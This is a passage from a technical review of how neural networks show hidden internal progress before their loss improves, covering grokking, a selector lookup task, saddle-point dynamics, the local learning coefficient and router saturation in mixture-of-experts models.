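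Sivasankar's other results make it less impressive that an internal measure changes before a network groks. Across these multiplication runs and a set of other operations, 179 of 180 networks grokked, and all 179 memorized their training data first. In every task, memorization preceded grokking by a larger average margin than neuron organization did, so a measure that responded only to memorization would appear to give an even earlier warning. Excluded loss is less vulnerable to this problem than most measures, since it falls during memorization and rises only afterward.

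When the neurons organized was also only weakly correlated with when a network grokked, with a rank correlation of 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ordering). In an earlier version of the paper, Sivasankar claimed that this kind of organization causes grokking and predicts the formation of the circuit, but withdrew both claims after rerunning the experiments.

### Measures that need no finished circuit

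*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that general-purpose measures, which assume nothing about the task, revealed hidden progress on parity, modular addition and permutation tasks. But it also states that these measures explain less about the mechanism than measures designed for one task.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses the entropy of the network's activations, which is high when they vary equally in many directions and low when most of the variation lies in a few. Calculating it takes about 8 milliseconds, so a developer could easily track it throughout training. According to the paper's guide, grokking is at most 1,000 steps away once entropy comes within 0.02 of a critical value. But the guide also lists a case in which entropy falls below that value and test accuracy stays low, which it attributes to an unsuitable architecture,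 so relying on low entropy alone could lead a developer to expect grokking that doesn't happen.

Another approach tracks how the weights move during training. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes earlier experiments on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, in which the weights moved mostly along one direction. Curvature at right angles to that direction began to increase sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalized. Suppressing the part of the gradient that pointed away from the main direction prevented grokking, so some movement in other directions seems necessary. Increasing the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner.

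A simple, general measure may not change before test performance does. Gu and colleagues proposed measuring the average distance between the network's representations of consecutive numbers, such as 41 and 42. This requires no Fourier transform, but they report that the distance changes at almost exactly the same time as test loss. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) describes a signal in the logits that precedes the rise in accuracy on addition modulo 37, but also reports that the signal increases just as accuracy begins to rise sharply, so any lead is probably short.

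Even restricted loss can fall too late to be a useful early sign. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted it to a task in which a network decides whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). In four runs, test accuracy stayed near chance for at least 5,000 steps after the network had fit its training data, and restricted loss began to fall only about 50 steps before test loss did.

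Lin and Wang found an earlier change by disturbing the networks. They restarted training from many points on the plateau, made weight decay slightly stronger or weaker for 500 steps, and then restored it. In one run, the network had memorized its training data by step 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about step 9,600. Disturbances before about step 5,000 had unpredictable effects on when the network generalized. Soon after that, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay consistently led to earlier generalization and weaker weight decay to later generalization. The loss barriers between disturbed and undisturbed copies collapsed at about the same time. The network therefore seems to have settled in one region of weight space more than 4,000 steps before it reached high test accuracy. In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the effects of weight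 decay became consistent.

For the even-or-odd task, Lin and Wang started with a pool of 1,000 networks, of which only 177 ever reached 95% test accuracy, and chose 30 with a clear, late jump. They did not run the same scan on the networks that failed, so we can't tell from the results whether an orderly response distinguishes a network that will generalize from one that won't. Like other copying experiments, this one gives no warning during the run.

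## An ambiguous lookup task: a routing head forms while the loss is flat

In modular addition, researchers could track the general solution only after working out what kind of circuit to look for. A lookup task from March 2026 is easier to monitor. During the loss plateau, the only thing left for the network to learn is how to use one extra input, and anyone can check whether it has learned this by scrambling that input.

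The task works like a phone directory in which 20 people share each surname. A surname narrows the search to 20 phone numbers, and the first name identifies the right one. In the experiment, a base string replaces the surname, and a short code called the selector replaces the first name. The models were small transformers with four layers of four attention heads each, trained mostly on tables of 3,000 to 36,000 entries.

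### The plateau at ln 20

Suppose each base string has K = 20 possible answers. A network that has learned which 20 belong to each string, but ignores the selector, can do no better than give each a probability of 5%. Its loss is then ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The networks reached this level within a few hundred steps and stayed close to it for thousands more before the loss fell almost to zero. The waiting time is the number of steps until the loss drops below a set fraction of ln K. With 20 answers for each of 1,000 base strings, it was about 3,950 steps. For most of that time, the network's confidence in any one answer stayed low.

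The number of possible answers determines the plateau's height but not its length, which depends on the size of the table. With 10,000 entries, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether each base string had 5, 10, 20 or 36 answers. With 20,000 entries, it lasted about 3,950 steps.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same pattern in a task closer to ordinary language. They trained transformers on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other facts. The loss on these facts plateaued at the level a model would reach by predicting from overall frequencies, such as how common each employer is, regardless of the person. Averaged over five seeds, the plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

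### Measuring use of the selector

The selector-shuffle gap shows whether a network uses the selector. It is the loss after shuffling the selectors among the questions, minus the ordinary loss, so it is zero when the network ignores the selector. The gap's onset preceded the drop in loss by an average of 0.52 ± 0.14 of the waiting time, or about 2,050 steps for a waiting time of 3,950 steps.

The researcher also checked whether the network was solving base strings one at a time. The table shows results for 200 base strings at K = 20.

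| Step | Share of waiting time | Mean accuracy | Strings with at least 80% of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 48% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 2,900 | 73% | 19.2% | 0% |
| 3,800 | 96% | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 5,900 | 149% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The network was getting slightly better at using the selector across many strings at once, rather than learning whole strings one by one. At a mean accuracy of 19.2%, a network learning one string at a time would have solved about 30 of the 200, but this one had solved none, even by the 80% standard.

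### Evidence for a routing head

The shuffle gap shows that the selector affects the outputs, but not which part of the network is responsible. To find out, the researcher replaced the output of each head with zeros. Partway through the transition at K = 20, zeroing one head in the first layer raised the loss by 1.72 nats, while zeroing any one of the other three raised it by just over 1 nat. This suggests that the head with the largest effect was the earliest to specialize in passing on the selector.

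The ablations are weaker evidence that this head formed during the plateau. Before the transition, removing it raised the loss by only 0.02 nats, which was the largest effect of any head but hardly changed the outputs. After the transition, removing any one of the four first-layer heads raised the loss by 3.3 to 3.7 nats. Losing only the selector would raise it by about 3.0, so either these heads had other functions by then, or zeroing their outputs disrupted later layers that had never received such inputs. Gated feed-forward networks and recurrent networks, which have no attention heads, also went through the plateau and the sudden transition, so the routing head is one way to solve the task but not the cause of the plateau.

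Attention gives more direct evidence of hidden progress in a similar case. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a single-head transformer to add neighboring numbers in a list, modulo 17. They measured the share of attention that fell on the numbers needed for each answer. This measures structure without reference to the finished network, because the task determines the right positions. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss barely fell.

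Gopalani and Hu then shortened the plateau by multiplying attention to the right positions by ten from the start of training, and lengthened it by multiplying that attention by 0.2 or 0.5. When they gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings from a trained network and trained the rest from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Giving it the trained feed-forward block instead made little difference.

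Zucchet and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their biographies. They saved a model's attention patterns at several points in training and made new models use those patterns from the start. Patterns saved later in the plateau generally let the new models learn faster, although the original model's loss had hardly changed between those points. So in both tasks, useful attention patterns formed during the plateau and affected how long it lasted.

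### Why the network waits at a saddle

At a saddle point, the loss has no slope in any direction, but it curves upward in some directions and downward in others. The network can leave without first increasing its loss, but the gradient nearby is so small that it moves slowly. In the lookup task at K = 20, the strongest upward curvature on the plateau was about 2.8 and the strongest downward curvature was about −0.005, which is 560 times weaker. After the transition, the lowest curvature was slightly positive, as it is at a minimum.

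A saddle forms easily when two parts of a network are useful only together. Here, a head must pass on the selector and later layers must respond to it. Neither lowers the loss without the other, so each improves slowly while the other is weak.

The simplest mathematical version comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) start from a known equation for a two-layer network, in which w is the strength of a learned association and s is its correct value:

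dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

When w is close to zero, it grows very slowly. If s is 1 and w starts at 0.001, w reaches 0.5, the midpoint of learning, at time 3.45. At half that time, w is 0.03, thirty times its starting value, but the squared error has fallen by only 6%. An alarm set at w = 0.03 would therefore precede the midpoint by half the waiting time, much like the lead in the lookup task. But the error depends only on w, so the lead comes entirely from where we put the two thresholds.

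This is only an analogy. After 30,000 steps, a two-layer linear network had not learned the lookup task, and its loss was still ln K and its shuffle gap still zero. To use the selector, a network must combine it with the base string in a way that linear networks can't.

### Why more noise makes the wait longer

The gradient from any one batch differs somewhat from the average over all the data. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch makes this noise matter more. In the lookup task, noise kept the network on the plateau longer, although it seems natural that noise would help it get off. Raising the learning rate sevenfold made the waiting time 3.6 times as long. With smaller batches, the network needed up to 1.8 times as many tokens, and the number of steps increased even more because each step contained fewer tokens.

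At K = 20, the average waiting time over three seeds was 5,750 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 and 30,300 at 0.003. At 0.005, at least one run failed to make the transition within 50,000 steps. At K = 5, the average did not rise consistently with the learning rate, and was shorter at 0.01 than at 0.007.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, explain how noise can hold a network at a saddle. Suppose the strength of a new connection is multiplied at each step by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the connection seems to grow. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so in a typical run it shrinks. In continuous time, if μ is the average growth rate and ζ the size of the random fluctuations relative to the connection, the logarithm of its strength grows at a rate of

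μ − ζ²/2

With enough noise, this rate is negative, and the connection tends to collapse back toward zero even though growing it would lower the loss. The argument holds only if the noise shrinks along with the connection, as it does when an absent component has zero gradient on every example.

Another explanation treats the learning rate as an extra penalty. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that training in finite steps behaves approximately like gradual training on a modified loss:

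L + (η/4) × average of ‖g‖²

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient on one batch. Gradients are small on the plateau and larger on the way out, so the penalty pushes the network back toward the plateau, and a higher learning rate strengthens the push. Ziyin and colleagues call this an entropic force. They observed a sign of it in an image classifier, whose gradients grew when the learning rate dropped partway through training. Both explanations fit the lookup results, but neither team studied that task.

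Noise has the opposite effect when a network has to cross a barrier of higher loss to reach a better solution. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) started a small linear network in a poor solution behind such a barrier. The network took about 5,500 epochs to escape, compared with about ten from a random start. Lower learning rates made the escape take exponentially longer, as the theory of noise-driven escape predicts. They varied only the learning rate, so the step size changed along with the noise.

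The lookup experiment has the same weakness, which makes its learning-rate result harder to interpret than its batch-size result. Aquino-Michaels (2026) separated the effects of step size and noise in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, using a different task in which a small recurrent network has to recall pairs of tokens from a sequence that is mostly distractions. Accuracy stays near 3% for hundreds or thousands of training steps and then jumps. Across 120 runs with five batch sizes and three learning rates, larger steps made escape from this plateau more likely and more noise made it less likely. Doubling the batch size at the same learning rate roughly tripled a run's chance of escaping in a given interval. Doubling the learning rate at the same batch size had little net effect, because the gain from larger steps and the loss from extra noise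 nearly canceled. The finding that noise delays escape from this kind of plateau therefore holds on a second task, but the finding that a higher learning rate delays it may not.

Corlouer and colleagues found that in linear networks, too, noisy training went through the same stages in the same order, and each stage took longer.

### A behavioral test would also have seen it early

The selector-shuffle gap is a behavioral measure, even though it is used as a sign of internal structure. A tester with no access to the weights could have computed it at every checkpoint just by changing the inputs and reading the output probabilities. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines nearly the same quantity, called "model reliance", for any prediction model.

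The ordinary loss might have been nearly as informative. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 10% and divides the rest evenly among the other 19. Its ordinary loss is 2.30 nats and its shuffled loss is 3.01, so the gap is 0.71, but the ordinary loss has also fallen by 0.69 from the plateau. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, either measure would register a change once the right answer had a probability of about 5.5%. The waiting time doesn't end until the right answer has a typical probability of 22%, if the cutoff is half of ln 20. Some of the lead therefore probably comes from this difference in thresholds. The gap can open well before the loss falls only if the selector changes the answers without yet improving them.

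Plain accuracy was also an early sign. A network that ignores the selector gives the same top answer to all 20 questions about a base string, so it gets at most one right, or 5%. Mean accuracy was already 8.3% at 48% of the waiting time. In a run with ten answers per string, where the limit is 10%, accuracy was 11.8% at 27% of the waiting time. Accuracy magnifies early progress here because a slight preference for the right answer is enough to make it the top choice, while the loss hardly moves. Metrics with a cutoff usually hide early progress, as exact match does.

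The size of the lead is also uncertain. Most lookup runs used a single seed, and where the researcher ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the waiting times was 22% to 71% of their mean. For K = 20, the reported waiting time is about 3,200 steps in one experiment, 3,950 in several others and 8,700 in another. Expressing the lead as a share of the waiting time makes such runs easier to compare, but a developer can't convert that share into steps until the wait is over.

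Aquino-Michaels's recall task shows that an internal measure may be a poor guide to when a plateau will end. In networks that never escaped the plateau and answered only about 3% to 14% of questions correctly, a simple decoder could recover 52% of the stored pairs from the network's memory, compared with about 5% with the wrong key. These networks held much of the information they needed but hadn't learned to retrieve it by the end of training. At step 600, gradients from different batches agreed more in runs that later escaped than in runs that didn't. But none of the measures that Aquino-Michaels took at a fixed early step predicted when a run would escape.

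## Stages in the loss landscape of small transformers

Researchers had to know what to look for to see hidden progress in modular addition or the lookup task. Developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's mechanisms form and change during training, also looks for changes nobody has described yet. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares this field to embryology and the study of finished networks to anatomy. The field's main measurement is the local learning coefficient, which describes how tightly the data constrain a network's weights at a checkpoint. Researchers can calculate it from the weights and the loss without knowing about any circuit.

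### What the coefficient measures

Suppose the weights are at a point where the loss is at a minimum. Some nearby settings of the weights have a loss at most ε above that minimum, and together they fill a volume V(ε). As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does the volume, approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula also includes a power of log(1/ε), which changes more slowly.)

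For a network with one weight and a loss of w², the loss is within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is the length of this interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2.

Steepness doesn't affect λ. A loss of 100w² makes the interval ten times narrower at every tolerance, but its length still shrinks as ε^(1/2). A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum of the two weights matters, so together they add 1/2 instead of 1. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights the network effectively uses, and researchers treat a lower value as a sign of a simpler solution.

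### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a sampler that starts at a checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push toward lower loss, a pull back toward the checkpoint, and random noise. The estimate is

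λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favors low loss. If the data constrain the weights only loosely, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. With no pull toward the checkpoint, an ideal sampler has an average loss of 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴, which gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

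In practice, samplers need careful tuning. If the steps are too large, the estimate can diverge, and if they are too small, sampling ends before the estimate converges. If the pull toward the starting point is too weak, the sampler moves to a better solution elsewhere. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists three combinations of settings for four experiments, with step sizes that vary sixfold.

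Another problem is that the theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the pull was strong enough, but they consider the reason an open problem.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters, and with attention heads but no feed-forward blocks, on ordinary text. They estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They marked a stage boundary wherever the slope was at or near zero. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, and how close to zero the slope must be. A developer watching the curve during training could confirm a boundary only after training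 had continued past it.

The researchers then looked for other changes in each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Behavior | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one | Information about position has almost no effect |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens | Starts using position; future circuit heads start to connect |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | In-context learning begins to develop | Two previous-token heads strengthen |
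| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Gets much better at using earlier text | Two induction heads form |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

In the first two stages, the coefficient and behavior changed together. The model's predictions came closest to two-token statistics around the boundary between LM1 and LM2. Removing positional information had almost no effect on predictions before that boundary but clearly hurt them after it.

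During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began writing to and reading from the same directions in the activations before the outputs or the attention patterns related to the circuit measurably changed. This structural change was visible in the heads' weights but not in the coefficient. As with restricted loss, the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the later checkpoints.

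The best evidence that the coefficient changes first is its fall in LM3, which started about 2,000 steps before LM4, the stage in which the induction heads formed. But a one-layer model, which cannot build this two-layer circuit, showed a similar fall between steps 400 and 900. In both models, the fall preceded a small bump in the loss. It may therefore be an early sign of a change, but it doesn't show which ability will develop. Hoogland and colleagues don't know what caused the fall.

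The first four stages appeared in all five runs, each with a different seed, although LM5 split into smaller stages in three of the runs.

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) found stages without using the coefficient. Parley trained small transformers to complete sentences from an artificial grammar and calculated from the grammar's rules where the loss should level off. At each plateau, another hidden grammatical variable appeared in the activations. Parley examined one representative checkpoint from each stage, so the results link structure to behavior but can't show which changed first.

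### What induction heads add

In-context learning is the ability to use earlier text in the prompt to make better predictions. Hoogland and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means the model gains more from the extra text. Kendiukhov reports that Olsson and colleagues (2022) found an abrupt improvement in every multi-layer model they studied, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The gain from extra text rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period.

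Timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues tested this by building the previous-token head's function into the attention mechanism, so that the whole circuit needed only one layer. With this change, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is strong evidence that forming the circuit produces the ability.

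The circuit's parts can still appear at different times. In the model Hoogland and colleagues studied, the previous-token heads strengthened before the induction heads. This fits Howe's finding that the previous-token score rose before the copying ability appeared. Several heads may also improve slowly and together produce a sudden jump in performance.

Researchers have also estimated the coefficient for one head at a time. Barez and colleagues report that heads with the same role had similar curves, and that researchers used the curves to find a previously undocumented circuit for common groups of tokens. This is good evidence that the method can find structure without a description of it, although it takes a lot of compute and has been tried only on toy models.

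### The regression transformer and its late decline

Hoogland and colleagues' second model had about 50,000 parameters. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs x and outputs y that followed a linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict y for the next x. The rule changed with every prompt, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict values near zero, whatever the examples |
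| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights near the output go to zero; unusually large inputs cause more errors |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The weight changes spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | No significant change found |

The coefficient was of little use as an early warning in the first two stages. The model's predictions were closest to zero slightly after the end of LR1, but that boundary was also clearly visible in the loss. In LR2, behavior partly settled first. At about step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a prompt, while the coefficient kept rising until about step 40,000.

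LR3 and LR4 are more interesting for safety because ordinary tests would have missed what happened. The coefficient fell substantially while performance on typical prompts kept improving, but the model got worse at inferring the rule from inputs with more than about three times the usual variance. Such inputs were very rare in training, so errors on them barely affected the average loss.

Most of this decline happened between steps 75,000 and 130,000, when the coefficient had already been falling for about 35,000 steps, so the structural change appears to have come early enough to be useful. But for inputs with more than about 30 times the usual variance, the model's predictions began drifting back toward zero at about step 23,000, before the coefficient started to fall. Whether structure or behavior changed first therefore depends on how unusual the test inputs were.

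A developer also could not have worked out what to test from a falling coefficient, and could at most have taken it as a reason to test a wider range of inputs. The coefficient fell in the language model as the previous-token heads strengthened, which was part of gaining an ability, but it fell in the regression model as that model became less reliable on rare inputs.

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that part of the fall in the coefficient came from layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations and multiplies each one by a learned weight. When one of these weights reaches zero, some later weights no longer affect the output, so the coefficient should fall. Many of the normalization weights approached zero, even though the researchers used neither weight decay nor dropout. Some began to do so halfway through LR2, before the coefficient began to fall. The researchers did not establish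 that this caused either the fall in the coefficient or the errors on large inputs.

### A general solution that forms and then disappears

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used a similar task but drew the rules from a fixed set. A model could learn to solve it in two ways. It could use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates a rule from the examples and works for rules the model has never seen, or it could memorize the set and favor the rules that best fit the examples.

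For example, suppose the only rules in the set are y = 2x and y = −x, and the noise has a variance of 0.125, as in the experiment. The table shows the slope that each method infers from a single example.

| True rule | Example (x, y) | Ridge regression | Memorized rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x, in the set | (1, 2) | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| y = x, not in the set | (1, 1) | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Memorizing gives better answers for familiar rules and much worse ones for the new rule.

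The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sets of rules of different sizes and tested them on new rules throughout training. With very few rules, the models went straight to memorizing. With 16 to 128 rules, they first moved toward ridge regression, and their loss on new rules fell. Then they memorized the training set, and their loss on new rules rose again. With 362 or more, they reached something close to ridge regression and stayed there until training ended. Models trained on 182 or 256 rules ended up somewhere in between.

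Depending on the data, runs with the same early behavior ended in either memorization or a lasting general solution. A researcher who found the general solution partway through training therefore could not assume it would last. Carroll and colleagues inferred each model's solution mainly from its outputs and did not identify the circuits, so their experiment is better evidence that a solution can be temporary than that a particular circuit disappeared.

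This is consistent with early commitment in copying experiments. Every copy of a network could pass through the general solution and still end up memorizing, in which case the outcome would be fixed before the structure that produces it formed.

In-context learning can be temporary in classification tasks too. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that learned to classify from examples in the prompt and later switched to a strategy that relied more on information stored in their weights. The original strategy lasted when the researchers changed the training data so that the examples in the prompt matched the item to be classified.

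### Why training might abandon a simpler solution

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch with a result from Bayesian statistics, in which data gradually shift probability between possible solutions. After n examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

and the solution with the lowest cost is the most probable. The first term grows faster than the second, so complexity matters most when there is little data and accuracy matters most when there is a lot.

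Suppose memorizing has a loss 0.01 lower than the general solution but a coefficient 20 higher. After 1,000 examples, the lower loss contributes 10 in favor of memorizing and the higher coefficient contributes 138 against it, so the general solution is more probable. After 100,000 examples, these contributions are 1,000 and 230, so memorizing is more probable. The change happens at about 20,000 examples.

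The measurements partly support this explanation. As the number of rules increased, memorizing had less of an advantage in loss. The estimated coefficient of the memorizing models rose with the number of rules and passed that of the general solution at about the point where the general solution began to appear temporarily. But the memorizing models' coefficient unexpectedly leveled off above 32 rules. Carroll and colleagues estimated these coefficients from fully trained models, so they did not test whether the coefficient could predict a switch during training.

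Training by small weight updates also differs from Bayesian inference. The formula implies that models should eventually switch to memorizing whenever it has a lower loss, but the models trained on the largest sets never switched, and the researchers don't know why. The tradeoff doesn't explain grokking either, since there the model learns the simpler solution second.

### Larger models and advance prediction

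*From Global to Local* (2025) reports that researchers have used this kind of sampling to interpret language models with up to 100 million parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extended the estimates to the larger Pythia models and found that the estimates closely tracked how far a model could be compressed. This supports the idea that the coefficient measures complexity in larger models, but it provides little evidence about whether structure settles before behavior.

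In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) test this more directly, using all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B and a task that requires closing nested brackets correctly. Using interventions alone, they first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Removing the information about open brackets from the relevant parts lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same amount of random information had little effect.

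At this scale, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the area around the checkpoint. A pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the estimate. Ji and colleagues therefore sampled nearby weight settings directly and kept only those that preserved the predictions.

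In that smaller area, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At one representative setting, the next-largest term typically changed it by only about 0.03%. This weakens the case for using the coefficient in larger models, because its theoretical advantage is that it also detects directions in which the loss rises as w⁴ or more slowly. But in the small regression model, Hoogland and colleagues could detect only one of the four stage boundaries with standard curvature measures.

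Ji and colleagues compared changes in total curvature with changes in how much the model relied on each head or feed-forward block. Between neighboring checkpoints, the median rank correlation was 0.51 after they accounted for overall loss, weight size and training step. It was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared each part's curvature with the typical change across the whole model. Most of the relationship was therefore a shared trend and could not show which circuit was forming. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the coefficient, was more specific to each part but barely tracked changes within the bracket circuit (0.09). These comparisons match changes over the same interval, so they don't test whether one change comes before the other.

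According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Researchers have matched its changes to known events after training. Howe successfully forecast copying ability using attention scores and early behavioral signs instead.

This line of research has come closest to prediction with *Patterning* (2026), which could predict whether a change to the training data would strengthen or weaken a small language model's induction circuit. It measured how the model's internal structure responded to slight changes in the data, then used the results to decide which data to emphasize. Giving more weight to repeated patterns made the circuit form earlier and more strongly, while suppressing them prevented it from forming. *Patterning* made these changes at the start of training and left adjusting the data in response to structure as it appears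 as a goal for later work.

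## When expert choices settle in mixture-of-experts language models

The local learning coefficient is hard to estimate in a model with a billion parameters. Routing is much easier to measure at that size, because anyone with the weights can list which experts process each token. Researchers can run the same text through two checkpoints and count how many expert choices match. In some layers of several open models, more than half of the choices match the final model's within the first 5% of training.

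### Router saturation

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, called this measure router saturation. Their model has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion of them for any one token. Each layer has 64 experts, and the router sends each token to eight. For a checkpoint at step t and a final checkpoint T,

saturation(t) = average over all tokens of |E(t) ∩ E(T)| / k

where E(t) is the set of experts that process a token at step t, k is the number of experts per token, and the bars count the experts that appear in both sets.

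Suppose an early checkpoint sends a token to experts 2, 9, 14, 23, 31, 40, 52 and 60, and the final model sends the same token in the same sentence to experts 2, 9, 14, 27, 31, 45, 52 and 61. Five of the eight match, so saturation for this token is 62.5%. Two unrelated routers that used all experts equally would match on one expert in eight on average, or 12.5%. If we compared only the expert with the highest probability, they would match 1.6% of the time.

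After 5,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, saturation in OLMoE had reached about 60% in the layers that settled fastest. (The paper calls this 1% of pretraining, but it is closer to 0.4% of the run's 5.1 trillion tokens.) Muennighoff and colleagues conclude from this that the model already uses the same eight experts as it will at the end. That is too strong, since 60% means only about five of the eight match. At 40% of pretraining, the highest figure was about 80%. Later layers generally settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest.

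*FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) released seven models with checkpoints from throughout training. In the largest, with 10.3 billion parameters, saturation rose sharply in the first few thousand steps, and most layers passed 70% by the midpoint of training. Deeper layers again tended to settle faster. Larger models settled more slowly than smaller ones, especially in their early layers. The two papers' results differ on the top-ranked expert. In OLMoE, the choice of top expert settled more slowly than the set of eight, whereas in FLAME-MoE agreement was higher for the few highest-ranked experts.

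*On DeepSeekMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning a router's scores into weights over experts. The usual softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If two experts score 4 and 1, it gives the first 95% of the weight. The alternative, a normalized sigmoid, maps each score to between 0 and 1, then rescales them to sum to one, which gives the first expert 57%. Up to about 60% of expert choices had settled after 5% of training, and routers with the sigmoid settled faster.

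The table puts these results in terms of tokens.

| Model | Tokens seen at checkpoint | Tokens in whole run | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 5.1 trillion | up to about 60% |
| OLMoE | 2 trillion | 5.1 trillion | up to about 80% |
| FLAME-MoE, largest | 11.6 billion | 23.1 billion | over 70% in most layers |
| Softmax and sigmoid models, 679 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 26.2 billion | up to about 60% |

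The midpoint of the FLAME-MoE run came after fewer tokens than the very early OLMoE checkpoint, which was taken at 20 billion tokens. Saturation was higher at the FLAME-MoE midpoint partly because the final model was only another 11.6 billion tokens away. If OLMoE's training had stopped at 20 billion tokens, saturation at that checkpoint would have been 100%. Saturation compares a checkpoint's routing with the final model's, so every run ends at 100%, whether or not routing has stopped changing. It measures only how much routing will change before the run ends, and it can't be computed until then.

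### Why routing can settle early

The first reports of early settling came from OpenMoE, an older family of open models. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), that work also tied routing to the token's identity. (Zhou and Zheng's team is not the one that measured tangent kernels.) OpenMoE sent the token "ed" to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". Its routing of such tokens looked almost the same at different checkpoints, even after the developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective.

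A router that depends mostly on token identity can learn which experts should process the token "ed" before the rest of the network has learned to use context. If its choices settled early, we could infer little from that about which abilities the model will develop later. In OLMoE's later layers, however, routing depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read.

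*OpenMoE* suggests that routing stays fixed because sending a token to an unfamiliar expert would raise the loss, so training pushes the token back to its usual one. *Grouter* (2026) reports that randomizing the router's outputs early in training did not make training collapse, but doing so later caused spikes in the loss and the gradients. Early on, the experts had apparently not yet become different enough for the assignments to matter much. The OpenMoE explanation could therefore explain why routes stay in place, but it explains less well why they settle in the first place.

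The same experiment helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. *Ban&Pick* (2025) cites OLMoE and OpenMoE as evidence that routers converge much earlier than experts, while *Grouter* attributes the experts' slow specialization to unstable early routing. Both can be right if many choices settle quickly and the rest keep changing. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) likewise describes routers that start with nearly random assignments, go through sharp temporary changes, and then reach a more stable distribution. All of this could easily happen within five thousand steps.

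### Was behavior less settled at the same checkpoints?

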